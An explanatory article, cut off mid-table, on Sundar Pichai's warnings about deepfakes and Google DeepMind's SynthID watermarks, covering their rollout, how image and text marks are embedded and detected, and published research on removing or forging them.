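# Sundar Pichai on deepfakes, SynthID watermarking and misinformation

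## What Pichai has said about deepfakes and the case he makes for watermarking

Sundar Pichai runs Google and has also run its parent company, Alphabet, since 2019. Since April 2023 he has publicly warned that artificial intelligence makes convincing fake video easy to produce. In that time he has also promoted SynthID, a family of invisible watermarks from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Google's AI tools put a SynthID mark into the images, video and audio they make, and Google offers free software that looks for the mark. By October 2026 OpenAI, the chip maker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao were also using SynthID.

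A deepfake is a video, image or recording made or altered with AI to show a person doing or saying something they did not. Misinformation is false or misleading content that spreads, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Provenance means where a piece of content came from and how it has changed since. Watermarks and Content Credentials both record it. A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself, such as in the pixels of a picture, that matching software can find. Content Credentials are signed information about origin and edits, attached to the file under a standard from the industry coalition C2PA. Editing or re-saving a file can remove its Content Credentials, whereas a watermark is part of the content and stays with it.

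A watermark can show that an image was made with AI, but not whether a post is misleading. If someone posts a genuine ten-year-old photograph of a flood today with a caption that names a different town, the post is misinformation. A watermark check would find nothing, because the photograph came from a camera. A museum's AI animation of a dinosaur carries a watermark even though it misleads nobody.

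### The warning and the first remedies, 2023

Pichai warned about deepfakes in a *60 Minutes* interview that CBS aired on 16 April 2023. When the interviewer, Scott Pelley, asked how great a risk the spread of disinformation was, Pichai replied that with AI "the scale of this problem will be much bigger", according to Rev's *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript*. He said it would soon be easy to make a video of Pelley or himself saying something they had never said. Such a video could look accurate, he said, and "on a societal scale, it can cause a lot of harm". Fox Business' *Google CEO sounds alarm on AI deepfake videos* noted that AI still images of public figures were already close to indistinguishable from real ones that spring, while cloned voices still sounded slightly robotic and AI video was even less polished.

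In that interview, Pichai proposed detection backed by law. He called the contest a "cat and mouse game" (Prakash, 2023, *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be ‘more profound’*) and compared it to the way Gmail keeps improving its spam filter. "We would need to do the same thing" with fake audio and video, he said, in a remark Rella later quoted in Entrepreneur. He did not expect detection to be enough, and he said regulation would eventually have to impose consequences on people whose deepfake videos harm society.

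The spam comparison fits watermarking badly. A spam filter checks every incoming message automatically and needs no help from the spammer, whereas a watermark detector finds only what a cooperating company chose to mark, and in most of Google's products it runs only when a user asks. Pichai described a general detector of fakes in April 2023, but Google went on to build a labelling scheme for its own output, which it later opened to partners.

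Pichai's emphasis changed within a month. At I/O, Google's annual developer conference, in May 2023, he named watermarking and metadata as two important approaches to identifying AI-made content. In its summary of the event, Google (2023) described a watermark as information that stays in an image "even through modest image editing". According to IPTC (2023), the press-industry body that maintains a widely used standard for photo metadata, Pichai said on stage that Google was building its models to include watermarking "from the start" and promised that every one of its AI-generated images would carry metadata. He did not return to deepfake laws in the published versions of his 2023, 2024 and 2026 keynotes.

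Google launched SynthID on 29 August 2023. In his opening remarks at Google Cloud Next, the company's conference for business customers, Pichai (2023) said Google wanted users to identify AI-generated content more easily. Selected customers of Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI models, could put an invisible mark on the images they generated and check for it later. Pichai made no claim about misinformation, but in DeepMind's launch text, *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID*, Gowal and Kohli (2023) wrote that being able to identify AI-made content was critical, partly "for helping prevent the spread of misinformation". They added that the tool was not foolproof against extreme manipulation of an image.

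Pichai has mostly kept to promising transparency, meaning that people will be able to find out whether AI made something, while DeepMind's staff connect SynthID to the larger problem of misinformation and then qualify that connection. Google DeepMind's product page, *SynthID*, calls the toolkit promising but "not a silver bullet" for misinformation or misattribution. Pichai has not promised that watermarks will end misinformation, but he does bring up deepfakes when he introduces SynthID, and an audience could easily take that larger promise from it.

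### From a beta for images to a public detector

Google extended SynthID to audio in November 2023, starting with its music model Lyria. James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, announced its expansion to text and video on stage at I/O on 14 May 2024. According to the keynote transcript on Coconote, he said Google had to consider how people might misuse its new image and video models, Imagen 3 and Veo, to spread misinformation, and he presented SynthID as a tool to help. In his written remarks, *Google I/O 2024*, Pichai (2024) covered the expansion in one sentence and referred readers to Manyika.

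In its post of the same day, *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024), DeepMind again said that telling people when media is AI-made could be important in helping to prevent the spread of misinformation, but that the method was not designed to directly stop motivated adversaries. DeepMind also said it would open-source the text watermark that summer so that other developers could build it into their models. It did so in October 2024.

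Until then, Google had no single public place to check a file. On 20 May 2025, Pushmeet Kohli, a DeepMind vice president who had co-written the 2023 launch text, announced one in *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025). Google had by then marked over 10 billion pieces of content, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported. But Thomson, Doyuran and Burgess (2025), in *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content*, found in June that early testers had to join a waitlist and that the tool worked mainly on content from Google's own services. Wider access came first through other products. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) says the check spread to the Gemini app, Chrome and Search in late 2025 and 2026.

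Pichai made his fullest case for watermarking at I/O on 19 May 2026. "As generative AI gets better, so does the need for greater transparency," said Pichai (2026) in *I/O 2026*. He claimed that people correctly identify high-quality deepfake videos only about a quarter of the time, and said SynthID had marked over 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio since its launch. Google was extending the SynthID check to Search and Chrome and adding a check for Content Credentials, which would show whether content came from a camera or from AI and whether anyone had edited it with generative tools. The SynthID check was available immediately in Search, through Google Lens and AI Mode, and was due in Chrome within weeks, according to TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create*.

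Pichai conceded that all this "only works at scale if more partners decide to watermark" their own content. Nvidia had signed up in 2025, and he now announced that OpenAI, Kakao and the synthetic-voice company ElevenLabs were joining. He also joked on stage that a fake of himself was obvious because he does not eat hamburgers, but The National (2026) reports that he added that this "might not be as clear to everyone else".

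The Detector opened to everyone in October 2026. Google's announcement, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026), is dated 7 October, while *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) puts the opening a day earlier. Anyone who signs in can upload an image, video or sound file, but not text, although Google had described the 2025 version as covering text. According to *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026), the site recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and support for Apple is coming "soon". ElevenLabs was not on the list nearly five months after Pichai had named it on stage, so signing a partner evidently doesn't mean that the public can check its content.

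The totals have grown quickly:

| Date | Marked since launch | Checks by users | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | over 10 billion pieces of content | no figure | SecurityBrief New Zealand |
| May 2026 | over 100 billion images and videos, 60,000 years of audio | 50 million so far in the Gemini app | Pichai; Rijo for the checks |
| October 2026 | more than 180 billion images and videos, 240,000 years of audio | more than 1 million a day in Search, the Gemini app and Chrome | Constantin |

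All of these figures come from Google, and the large ones count marks applied rather than fakes caught. Most of the marked items are probably harmless. In the same speech, Pichai said that users had made more than 50 billion images with Google's Nano Banana models alone, and people make such pictures mostly for their own use or amusement. The totals also don't show what share of all AI-made content carries a mark. Calculating that share would require knowing how much AI-made content exists, including the output of tools that mark nothing, and Google has given no figure for this.

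A rough comparison of the columns shows that Google and its partners were applying more than 500 watermarks for every check. Between 19 May and 7 October 2026, the total number of watermarked images and videos rose by about 80 billion, or some 570 million a day, while users requested a little over one million checks a day. This suggests that checking is still rare, though it doesn't prove failure, since few people need to verify images such as a friend's cartoon avatar.

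### The argument in four premises

Pichai has never laid his case out as an argument. The following reconstruction draws on his remarks from 2023 to 2026.

1. People cannot reliably tell AI-made media from real media by looking or listening.
2. A watermark that goes in when AI makes the content is still readable when the content reaches people.
3. Most makers of AI content apply such a watermark.
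4. People check, and they read the result correctly.

If all four claims hold, people can find out when something they are looking at came from AI. Each claim has some basis in what Pichai or Google said. The quarter figure supports the claim about human eyesight, and the 2023 description of a mark that outlasts modest editing supports the claim about survival. The concession about partners shows that coverage was still incomplete in May 2026. On checking, Pichai said that millions of people were using the detector in the Gemini app and that Google planned to give more people easy access to it.

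The rates of coverage, survival and checking multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that AI companies mark 80% of the deepfakes in circulation, 80% of those marks survive, viewers check 80% of the fakes whose marks survived, and they read 80% of the results correctly. Viewers then identify about 41% of the fakes by watermark (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). One very low rate keeps the result low, however high the other three are. If viewers check one fake in a hundred, they identify at most 1% of the fakes by watermark, even if every fake has a mark that survives.

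People's ability to spot deepfakes by eye sets the baseline that the watermark has to improve on. If viewers already spot a quarter of deepfakes unaided, and the 41% is spread evenly over those they would spot and those they would miss, the watermark adds about 31 percentage points (0.41 × 0.75). If they already spot 60%, it adds only about 16. A watermark therefore helps more when people are worse at spotting deepfakes, which is presumably why Pichai leads with the statistic.

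An even spread is a generous assumption, however, because people tend to check what they already suspect, and a convincing fake gives them little reason for suspicion. This puts the claim about eyesight in tension with the claim about checking. As deepfakes become more convincing, people need the tool more, but the fakes themselves will prompt them to use it less often. An automatic label shown to everyone who sees the content would avoid this problem. A website where people must upload a file does not, and a button in Search or Chrome helps only somewhat, since users still have to think of pressing it.

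Watermarking can reduce misinformation only if the false content was made by AI and knowing this changes what people believe or share. The flood photograph, for example, was not made by AI. Pichai's more modest promise of transparency does not depend on these conditions, but his 2023 warning was about harm to society, and SynthID addresses that warning only if both are met.

### Whether people can spot a deepfake by eye

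Pichai's only evidence on how well people can spot deepfakes is his figure of about a quarter of the time, which he introduced with "research shows" without naming a study. The figure is weak support because he did not say who took part, how many videos they saw, when the test took place or which software made the fakes.

It is also unclear what the 25% figure measures. It is probably a hit rate, meaning that people recognized about one in four high-quality fakes and took the rest for real. It is less likely to be an overall score on a mix of real and fake videos, because guessing would get about 50% right if the two were equally common, and people would have had to do far worse than that.

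A hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing what share of real videos the same people wrongly called fake. If that share was also 25%, the participants could not tell the two apart and answered "real" three times out of four either way. If it was 5%, they still missed most fakes, but in a test with equal numbers of real and fake videos, a verdict of "fake" would have been right 25 times out of 30, or 83% of the time. Pichai's sentence is compatible with both cases, but they have different consequences for his argument. In the first case, viewers need outside help with every video. In the second, they need it most for the fakes that arouse no suspicion, which are also the ones people are least likely to upload to a detector.

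The age of the test also matters. AI video still looked unpolished in the spring of 2023, and Google has released several generations of video models since. If the one-quarter figure comes from older fakes, it may well understate how easily current ones pass as real. That would help Pichai's case, but it is an inference from improvements in the software, not from tests of viewers. The figure also covers only "high-quality" deepfakes, the hardest to detect, so it can't be applied to all the deepfakes people see, many of which are crude. It doesn't cover still images or cloned voices either, for which the premise would need separate evidence.

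Fakes can be easier or harder to spot in a laboratory test than in ordinary viewing. Test participants usually know that some of the videos are fake and look for flaws, whereas someone scrolling through a feed does not. But the person at home may know things about the speaker, can see who posted the clip, and can look for other reports of the same event. In his hamburger joke, for example, Pichai recognised the fake from what he knew about his own diet, without inspecting the pixels, and he said himself that most viewers lack that knowledge.

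Pichai's argument doesn't depend on the statistic, only on the weaker claim that good deepfakes fool a substantial share of people when nothing else gives them away. The progress of video models since 2023 makes that plausible. But how much a watermark would help depends on how often people are fooled now, and the quarter figure is weak evidence of that until Google names the study behind it.

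## How SynthID marks images, video, audio and text

People who can't tell by eye whether something is AI-generated have to rely on software, and there are several kinds. A watermark detector checks only for its own signal, so a picture without a SynthID mark may be genuine or may come from an AI tool that doesn't use SynthID. A classifier needs no hidden signal. It learns from examples of human and AI work, then uses style or statistical traces to estimate which of the two a new item resembles. Software that reads Content Credentials checks only the signed record attached to the file.

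People can run a classifier on any content, but its results are less dependable. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) note in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* that text classifiers do poorly on kinds of writing missing from their training data and may wrongly flag work by non-native speakers more often. Classifiers also depend on differences between human and machine writing, which may shrink as models improve. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) add in *SynthID-Image*, DeepMind's account of its image system, that even a reliable classifier would not necessarily establish provenance, because a picture's exact origin would usually remain unknown.

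Google uses both watermarks and Content Credentials because each makes up for a weakness of the other. A watermark remains when a file loses its metadata, but it holds little information. The version Google offers partners carries 136 bits, enough for about 17 letters of plain text but far too little for a history of edits. Content Credentials can hold that history, and a camera can use them to sign a genuine photograph, whereas SynthID marks only content that AI has made or altered.

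### Images, video and audio

SynthID's image system consists of two neural networks, an encoder that adds the mark and a decoder that looks for it. The encoder takes a finished picture and returns a copy with slightly different pixels. The changes depend on the picture. The decoder takes any picture and returns a score, which is high when the mark is probably there. It works without the original picture or the prompt.

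In training, the encoder turns a picture x into a marked copy f(x), and the software then applies a random everyday change τ, such as a crop, a rotation or compression. The decoder g should answer +1 for the altered marked copy and −1 for an unmarked picture altered in the same way. With ℓ as the penalty for a wrong answer, training reduces the average of

ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1)

while keeping the visible difference between x and f(x) below a fixed limit. Missed marks raise the total, and so do false alarms.

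Because the encoder works on finished pictures, it can mark the output of any generator, including future ones. Some other methods add the mark while the model is generating the picture. They can leave image quality intact, but each is tied to a particular model, so a company with many models would need many detectors. Gowal and colleagues wanted one scheme for everything Google makes, so they accepted a small change to every picture and some extra computing time. They also expected decoders to run far more often than encoders, because social networks and search engines would check most of what people share. Users still rarely check content themselves, so that expectation depends on platforms scanning it automatically.

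The encoder can also hide a short message, called the payload, in the watermark. The payload can record which model or customer made the picture, so one decoder works for all of them. DeepMind treats detecting the watermark and reading the payload as separate tasks, so the decoder can detect a watermark even when damage has corrupted the payload.

DeepMind has to balance image quality, robustness and payload, which is the number of bits the watermark carries. A stronger change to the pixels survives more damage and has room for more bits, but people are more likely to see it. If the mark has to stay invisible, a longer message is harder to recover after cropping or compression. Logos, pixel art and other pictures with few colours have little detail to hide a mark in, and one way to avoid spoiling nearly uniform images is to leave them unmarked.

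Any test of the decoder also has to account for its false positive rate, the share of unmarked items it wrongly reports as marked. The decoder reports a mark when an item's score is above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold finds more marks but also produces more false alarms. Because the share of marks found means little without the false positive rate, researchers fix that rate first, often at 0.1%, and then report how many of the marks the detector finds. At 0.1%, a million unmarked pictures would produce about 1,000 false alarms.

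For live use, Gowal and colleagues prefer to compare each picture's score with the scores of pictures known to be unmarked. If k of n unmarked pictures score at least as high as the new picture, its p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1). For example, if four of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high, the p-value is 0.05%, low enough for the detector to report a mark if the limit is 0.1%. A similar comparison with marked pictures allows the detector to return no verdict when the evidence is unclear.

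DeepMind has published benchmark results for SynthID-O, the variant it offers to partners. Gowal and colleagues watermarked 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, then applied 30 kinds of edit that people can easily make with a phone or photo app, including flips, filters, added text and combinations of edits. They ran the same test on seven other watermarking models. The closest competitors overall were WAM and VideoSeal-1.0, both from Meta.

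| Change to the picture | SynthID-O | WAM | VideoSeal-1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 99.98% |
| All 30 kinds, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% | about 89% |
| All 30 kinds, most severe strength | 99.72% | 83.37% | about 77% |
| Combined edits only, most severe strength | 98.06% | 55.96% | about 31% |

*Share of marks found at a 0.1% false positive rate, from Gowal and colleagues.*

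Reading the payload was harder than detecting the watermark. After the most severe combined edits, SynthID-O recovered about 89% of the bits, so about 14 of the 136 were wrong on average. The test did not use error correction, which could fix some of these errors. Without it, a decoder might detect SynthID in a picture but fail to identify which partner's model made it.

To measure quality, Gowal and colleagues collected 10,000 human ratings for each watermark, half on marked and half on unmarked versions of 1,000 pictures from Google's Imagen model. Raters looked for visible flaws without seeing the original beside the marked copy. SynthID-O caused the smallest rise in reported flaws, and StegaStamp, a system from 2020, caused the largest. StegaStamp shows the trade-off between durability and image quality. Under the most severe noise, it kept 100% of its marks, slightly more than SynthID-O's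 99.96%, but people could see its changes to the pictures.

These are strong results for ordinary edits, but DeepMind was testing its own product and chose the 30 edits itself. It trains SynthID to withstand a wide range of such edits, while Gowal and colleagues say that the makers of earlier systems worked from incomplete lists. Part of SynthID-O's lead is therefore probably because its training more closely matched the test. The benchmark also covers the partner variant, not the version in Google's own products, and ordinary edits are much easier to withstand than deliberate attempts to remove the watermark.

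SynthID takes the same approach to video and audio. Google DeepMind puts a mark into the pixels of every video frame, using a technique that builds on its image and audio watermarks, and puts the audio mark into the sound itself. Software can add these marks while the model is still generating the rest of the clip, which saves time. The benchmark figures cover only still images, so they do not show how well video or audio marks survive.

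### Text and tournament sampling

A picture has plenty of pixels to adjust, but there are few ways to change a finished text without changing its meaning, as Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) pointed out. Google therefore marks text while the model is writing it. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and then draws one at random. SynthID changes only the draw, using a method that Dathathri and colleagues call tournament sampling. Treating each token as a whole word, it works like this:

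1. The software combines a secret key with the last few words, four in the published experiments, and uses them to give every word in the vocabulary a score g of 0 or 1. The scores look random to anyone without the key, but the same key and preceding words always produce the same scores.
2. It draws candidates for the next word according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word may come up several times.
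3. It pairs the candidates and keeps the one with the higher score in each pair, choosing at random when they tie.
4. The winners go through further rounds, each with a fresh set of scores, until one word is left.

Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Actually running 30 rounds would require more than a billion candidates for each word, but software can calculate the final probabilities directly.

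The calculation for one round with two candidates is short. A word u beats a different word v every time if only u scores 1, half the time if their scores are equal, and never if only v scores 1. Adding up the chances over all possible pairs gives u's new probability:

q(u) = p(u) × (1 + g(u) − Σp·g)

Here p is the model's original probability for a word, and Σp·g is the total original probability of all the words that scored 1. *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula by finding the watermark that raises the scores most within a limit on how much it changes the probabilities.

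Suppose a model has written "The soup was" and considers three next words:

| Next word | Original probability | With scores 1, 0, 0 | With scores 0, 1, 1 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| good | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| cold | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

With the scores 1, 0, 0, the sum Σp·g is 0.5, so the probability of "hot" becomes 0.5 × (1 + 1 − 0.5) = 0.75. With the opposite scores, 0, 1, 1, it becomes 0.25. Every pattern of scores is as likely as its opposite, and their effects always cancel out, so no word's probability changes on average over many keys. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates DeepMind's theorem that this holds for any number of rounds.

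This balance holds only on average, though. With one fixed key, the same preceding words always favour the same next words, so a model's answers to a repeated question become more alike. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge this loss of variety. Within a single answer, their software skips the mark wherever a run of four tokens has already occurred, because the repeated bias could make the text repeat itself.

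If the model gives the next word a probability of 1, the formula leaves it at 1 whatever the score, so the watermark can only affect the choice when more than one word is possible. Averaged over keys, the word that wins one round has an expected score of 0.5 + 0.25 × (1 − Σp²), where Σp² is the sum of the squared probabilities. This comes to 0.655 for the soup example, but for a word with a probability of 1 it is 0.5, the same as chance. Short factual answers, such as the name of France's capital, and poems that the model recites from memory therefore carry practically no signal.

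To check a text, the detector uses the key to recompute every word's scores and averages them. It doesn't need the language model. In unmarked text the average should be close to 0.50. If a marked text has one score per word and averages 0.56 over 200 words, it is 1.7 standard deviations above chance. About 4% of unmarked texts would also score that high. Over 1,000 words, the same average is 3.8 standard deviations above chance, and fewer than one unmarked text in 10,000 would reach it. The average can therefore be strong evidence of a watermark in a long essay but is weak evidence in a social media post.

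Mixing in human writing also weakens the signal. If those 1,000 marked words are part of a 10,000-word document, the overall average falls to 0.506, only 1.2 standard deviations above chance. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), Meta's paper on a competing text watermark, reports a similar effect for 400 marked tokens placed inside Wikipedia text. Testing the whole document no longer detected the mark once the document passed about 4,000 tokens, but searching smaller sections still detected it at 12,000.

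Adding rounds gives each word more scores, but each round helps detection less than the one before, because earlier rounds use up some of the choice it needs. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that this decline is unavoidable in all existing layered watermarks that preserve the average probabilities. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains that DeepMind's weighted detector accounts for the decline by giving early rounds more weight.

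### The Gemini test and the open-source release

Dathathri and colleagues published the text method in *Nature* in October 2024, along with a live test of whether it made Gemini's answers worse. Google sent a random share of queries to a watermarked version of Gemini and an equal number to an unmarked one. Across nearly 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%. Both differences slightly favoured the watermarked version and were well within the range expected by chance. A smaller controlled study, in which raters compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side, found no significant difference.

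This is good evidence that the mark does not noticeably harm the answers, although the live test counted only users who chose to press a button. The live test did not measure detection, which Dathathri and colleagues tested on much smaller models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B). They allowed a false positive rate of 1%, ten times the rate in the image benchmark. They noted that larger or more advanced models tend to have less randomness in their choice of next word, which leaves less room for a mark. Detection may therefore be harder on today's models than in those tests.

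Google made the text method open source on 23 October 2024. According to Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024), the release gave Transformers, a widely used software library, code that marks text during generation, a detector that developers can train, and an example of how to train it. Google DeepMind's own repository has reference code not intended for production use and a simpler weighted-average detector that needs no training. Each developer chooses a set of keys and should keep them secret, since anyone who has them could copy the watermark. The release therefore lets developers mark and check text from their own models, but it doesn't let outsiders check text from Gemini. They can't use Google's public SynthID Detector for this either, because it doesn't accept text.

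Google has made SynthID-O available to partners but has not released the image system's encoder or decoder to the public. Gowal and colleagues explain that open models would make attacks easier, since anyone could study the decoder directly or produce matching pairs of marked and unmarked pictures. Without the models, outside researchers cannot repeat DeepMind's image benchmark unless Google cooperates.

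Later research has questioned the trainable text detector, known as the Bayesian detector, which learns from examples to estimate the probability that a text carries the mark. Sander and colleagues at Meta, which has a competing product to promote, object that the detector offers no guaranteed false positive rate. In their tests it also performed much worse on text unlike its training data, and they could not reproduce results comparable to DeepMind's. They also complain that the detector is not open source, which conflicts with the Hugging Face release. Computing's *Google open sources SynthID AI watermarking toolkit* also quotes Google as saying it provides the detector both there and on GitHub.

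The objection about false positives is still sound. Dathathri and colleagues set their threshold by measuring scores on human answers to similar questions, and an error rate measured that way may not hold for other text, such as legal documents or writing in another language. The plain average avoids this problem because its behaviour on unmarked text follows from the odds of a coin toss and requires no training. Weighting the rounds also seems to gain little. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) reports that the weighted and plain averages perform almost equally well. DeepMind describes the Bayesian detector as more powerful, but the plain average is safer for accusing a particular writer of using AI, even if it misses more marked text.

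## Whether the watermark survives editing, removal and forgery

In its own benchmark, DeepMind detected almost every SynthID watermark after ordinary edits, yet academic critics have said since 2023 that people can strip the watermarks from AI images. Both can be right. DeepMind was measuring robustness, which is how well a watermark survives ordinary edits such as cropping or taking a screenshot. The critics are concerned with security, or how well it resists someone trying to remove or fake it.

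The training formula makes the difference exact. DeepMind trains SynthID to keep the average penalty low over random everyday changes τ. A secure watermark would have to keep the penalty low for the worst change an attacker could find:

removal: max over τ of ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1)

forgery: max over τ of ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1)

Here τ can be any change that leaves the picture usable. Gowal and colleagues write that the training this requires remains largely unsolved. In their benchmark, the partner variant SynthID-O missed about two watermarks in 10,000 after edits of random strength. Someone who crops a holiday picture will almost never run into such a failure, but an attacker can search for one, including with edits beyond the 30 in the test.

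### Ordinary handling

A hoax from July 2026 is consistent with the benchmark. A fake image of the US senator Mitch McConnell circulated during speculation about his health, after he went into hospital in June. The SynthID mark was still readable after people took screenshots of the image and shared them on several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. This is useful evidence because nobody at DeepMind chose the edits. But it is only one case, and failures are less likely to be reported, because a check that found no mark would not have led to a story about SynthID.

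Other companies' marks do not always survive editing as well. The EBU reports that in July 2026 Reuters found Meta's detector failed to recognise some of Meta's own AI images after cropping. In DeepMind's benchmark, 99.97% of SynthID-O's marks survived the most severe geometric changes, compared with 76% for Meta's WAM and about 52% for VideoSeal-1.0. The two findings are only loosely comparable, since Meta's public detector looks for Content Seal, which is not listed in DeepMind's benchmark.

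The watermark is much more fragile in text. Google DeepMind (2024) acknowledged that the detector's confidence can drop greatly when someone thoroughly rewrites a marked text or translates it. People routinely rewrite and translate text with no wish to hide anything. Pichai's examples are mostly pictures and video, so this weakens his case less than it would weaken a plan to catch AI-written essays.

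### The impossibility argument and its reply

In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang and colleagues argued that any watermark can be removed by an attacker who can judge whether an altered version is as good as the original and can make small changes with a reasonable chance of preserving that quality.

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) explains how the conclusion follows for text. Every acceptable answer to a prompt can be treated as a point on a map, with a path between two points wherever one small change turns one answer into the other. An attacker who keeps making random changes, and rejects those that lower the quality, takes a random walk across this map. If every point is within reach and the walk does not settle into a fixed cycle, then after enough steps the attacker's position no longer depends on where the walk began. The watermark was a property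 of the starting text, so the final text probably lacks it. This reasoning does not depend on how the watermark works, so it also applies to watermarks that have not been invented yet.

The number of steps is another matter. It has an upper bound proportional to

1/(1 − g) × log(1/(π·ε))

where g, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly the walk forgets its start, π is the long-run probability of the least likely text, and ε is how much dependence on the start may remain. With g at 0.9 the first factor is 10, and with g at 0.9999 it is 10,000. Nobody can calculate g for real writing, because there are too many possible texts. The proof therefore shows that removal eventually succeeds if the assumptions hold, and leaves open whether it takes an afternoon or a century.

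The attack in the proof also preserves quality but not necessarily meaning, so the walk may end at a different essay that answers the same question equally well. That might suit someone who needs any passable essay, but someone making a political deepfake needs the picture to keep showing the same politician doing the same thing. The attacker could count a change of meaning as a loss of quality, but this rules out many of the walk's possible paths and may slow it.

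Harel-Canada and colleagues tested both assumptions on texts generated by a Llama model, each carrying one of three watermarks, none of them SynthID. To test whether repeated editing erases a text's origin, they took two answers to the same prompt, altered one of them up to 1,000 times, and asked a language model which answer the altered text came from. If the edits had erased the origin, the model would have been right about half the time. It was right in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and stronger models correctly identified the origin in the rest.

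The researchers then compared automated judges of quality with human ratings of 795 altered texts. The best judge scored 77.4% on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong approvals and wrong rejections. People thought about a quarter of the changes it approved had made the text worse. An attack can involve hundreds of changes, so these mistakes accumulate. On average, the attacks removed the watermark 26.1% of the time, but only 10.5% of the time once human reviewers had excluded texts whose quality had suffered.

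These results make the attack less of a practical threat, but the proof still holds under its assumptions. An attacker also does not need the text to forget its origin completely. About a quarter of the attacks removed the mark even though the texts remained traceable to their starting points. Slow forgetting means the attack is not guaranteed to succeed, but it still can. A 10.5% success rate is a modest obstacle to someone with several texts to try. If the attempts are independent, ten of them give a 67% chance of at least one success.

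The reply is also about text. A picture has far more room than a paragraph for small changes that nobody notices, so the low success rates for text do little to support Pichai's argument, which rests mainly on images and video.

### Deliberate removal

The watermark has done worse in tests on images. A team led from the University of Waterloo reported in 2025 that it could remove watermarks more than half the time across a range of systems, including SynthID. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks cannot deter deepfakes* (2025) goes further, saying that an attacker can remove any AI image watermark, even without knowing its design or whether the picture has one. Success more than half the time is a weaker result than that. If removal fails on four pictures in ten, a platform that scans every upload still catches many of the fakes. But the finding that attackers need no inside knowledge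 is awkward for DeepMind, which relies partly on keeping its models private.

An academic test in August 2026 defeated SynthID's image watermark in all 20 pictures tried. The sample is small, so the result is also compatible with a true success rate of around 86%. An attack that fails on one picture in seven would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. Even at that rate, the watermark would be far too easy to defeat to be relied on against a deliberate attack.

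The detector in that test was the one built into Gemini, Google's chatbot, and it has made mistakes. In January, The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini repeatedly about an altered photograph that the White House had posted. Gemini first reported traces of Google's AI, then called the picture authentic, and then said that Google's AI had not made it. In July, Lead Stories (2026) found that when users uploaded more files to the same chat, Gemini kept repeating its result for the first one. Google said on 16 July that it had fixed the fault.

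Gemini's "no watermark" answer may therefore be a chatbot error rather than a sign that the mark was damaged. Random errors are unlikely to produce the same answer 20 times in a row, but a systematic fault like the one in July could. The result is stronger evidence of damage if Gemini found the mark in the same pictures before the attack. Reading the decoder's score directly would avoid the problem, but outsiders do not have the decoder.

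*Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, a paper by Omidi, Dong and Wang for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, reports a weakness in the plain-average score used by SynthID's text version.

Critics had reached similar conclusions about watermarks in general before most people could use SynthID. Soheil Feizi, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, said in 2023 that no reliable image watermark existed and that his group had broken all those it tried, according to TRAILS's *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them*. The University of Maryland's *Watermarks Aren't the Silver Bullet for AI Misinformation* describes the same research, which appeared within weeks of SynthID's launch and so is weak evidence about the current version.

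Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, took a milder view in 2023. He thought robust watermarks were part of the solution but could not be enough alone. A 2024 *Nature* editorial, quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review, called it "comparatively easy for a determined individual to remove a watermark".

Some researchers expect people to evade watermarks but still want them used. The computer scientist Junfeng Yang predicts in Science News Explores' *Google now adds watermarks to all its AI-generated content* that "truly malicious people" will get around any legal requirement to use watermarks. Furong Huang, who was helping to run a contest in erasing image watermarks, says in the same article that watermarking makes detection much more reliable. Both can be right if most AI content comes from people who don't try to hide that it is AI-generated.

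### Forged marks

Forgery means putting a watermark on content that the AI system did not make. A false mark on a genuine photograph may do more harm than a missing mark on a fake, because a missing mark proves little, while a detected mark appears to prove that AI was involved. Someone caught on camera could use that result to dismiss real evidence.

Suppose investigators check 10,000 fakes that left the generator with a watermark and 10,000 genuine photographs without one. If the detector finds 99.72% of the watermarks, as in DeepMind's harshest test, and wrongly reports a watermark in one of every 1,000 unmarked pictures, it will miss 28 fakes and flag 10 genuine photographs.

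| What attackers do | Fakes the detector reports | Genuine photos the detector reports | Share of reports that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9,972 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Strip the mark from half the fakes | 4,991 | 10 | 0.2% |
| Put a mark on 1% of the genuine photos | 9,972 | 110 | 1.1% |

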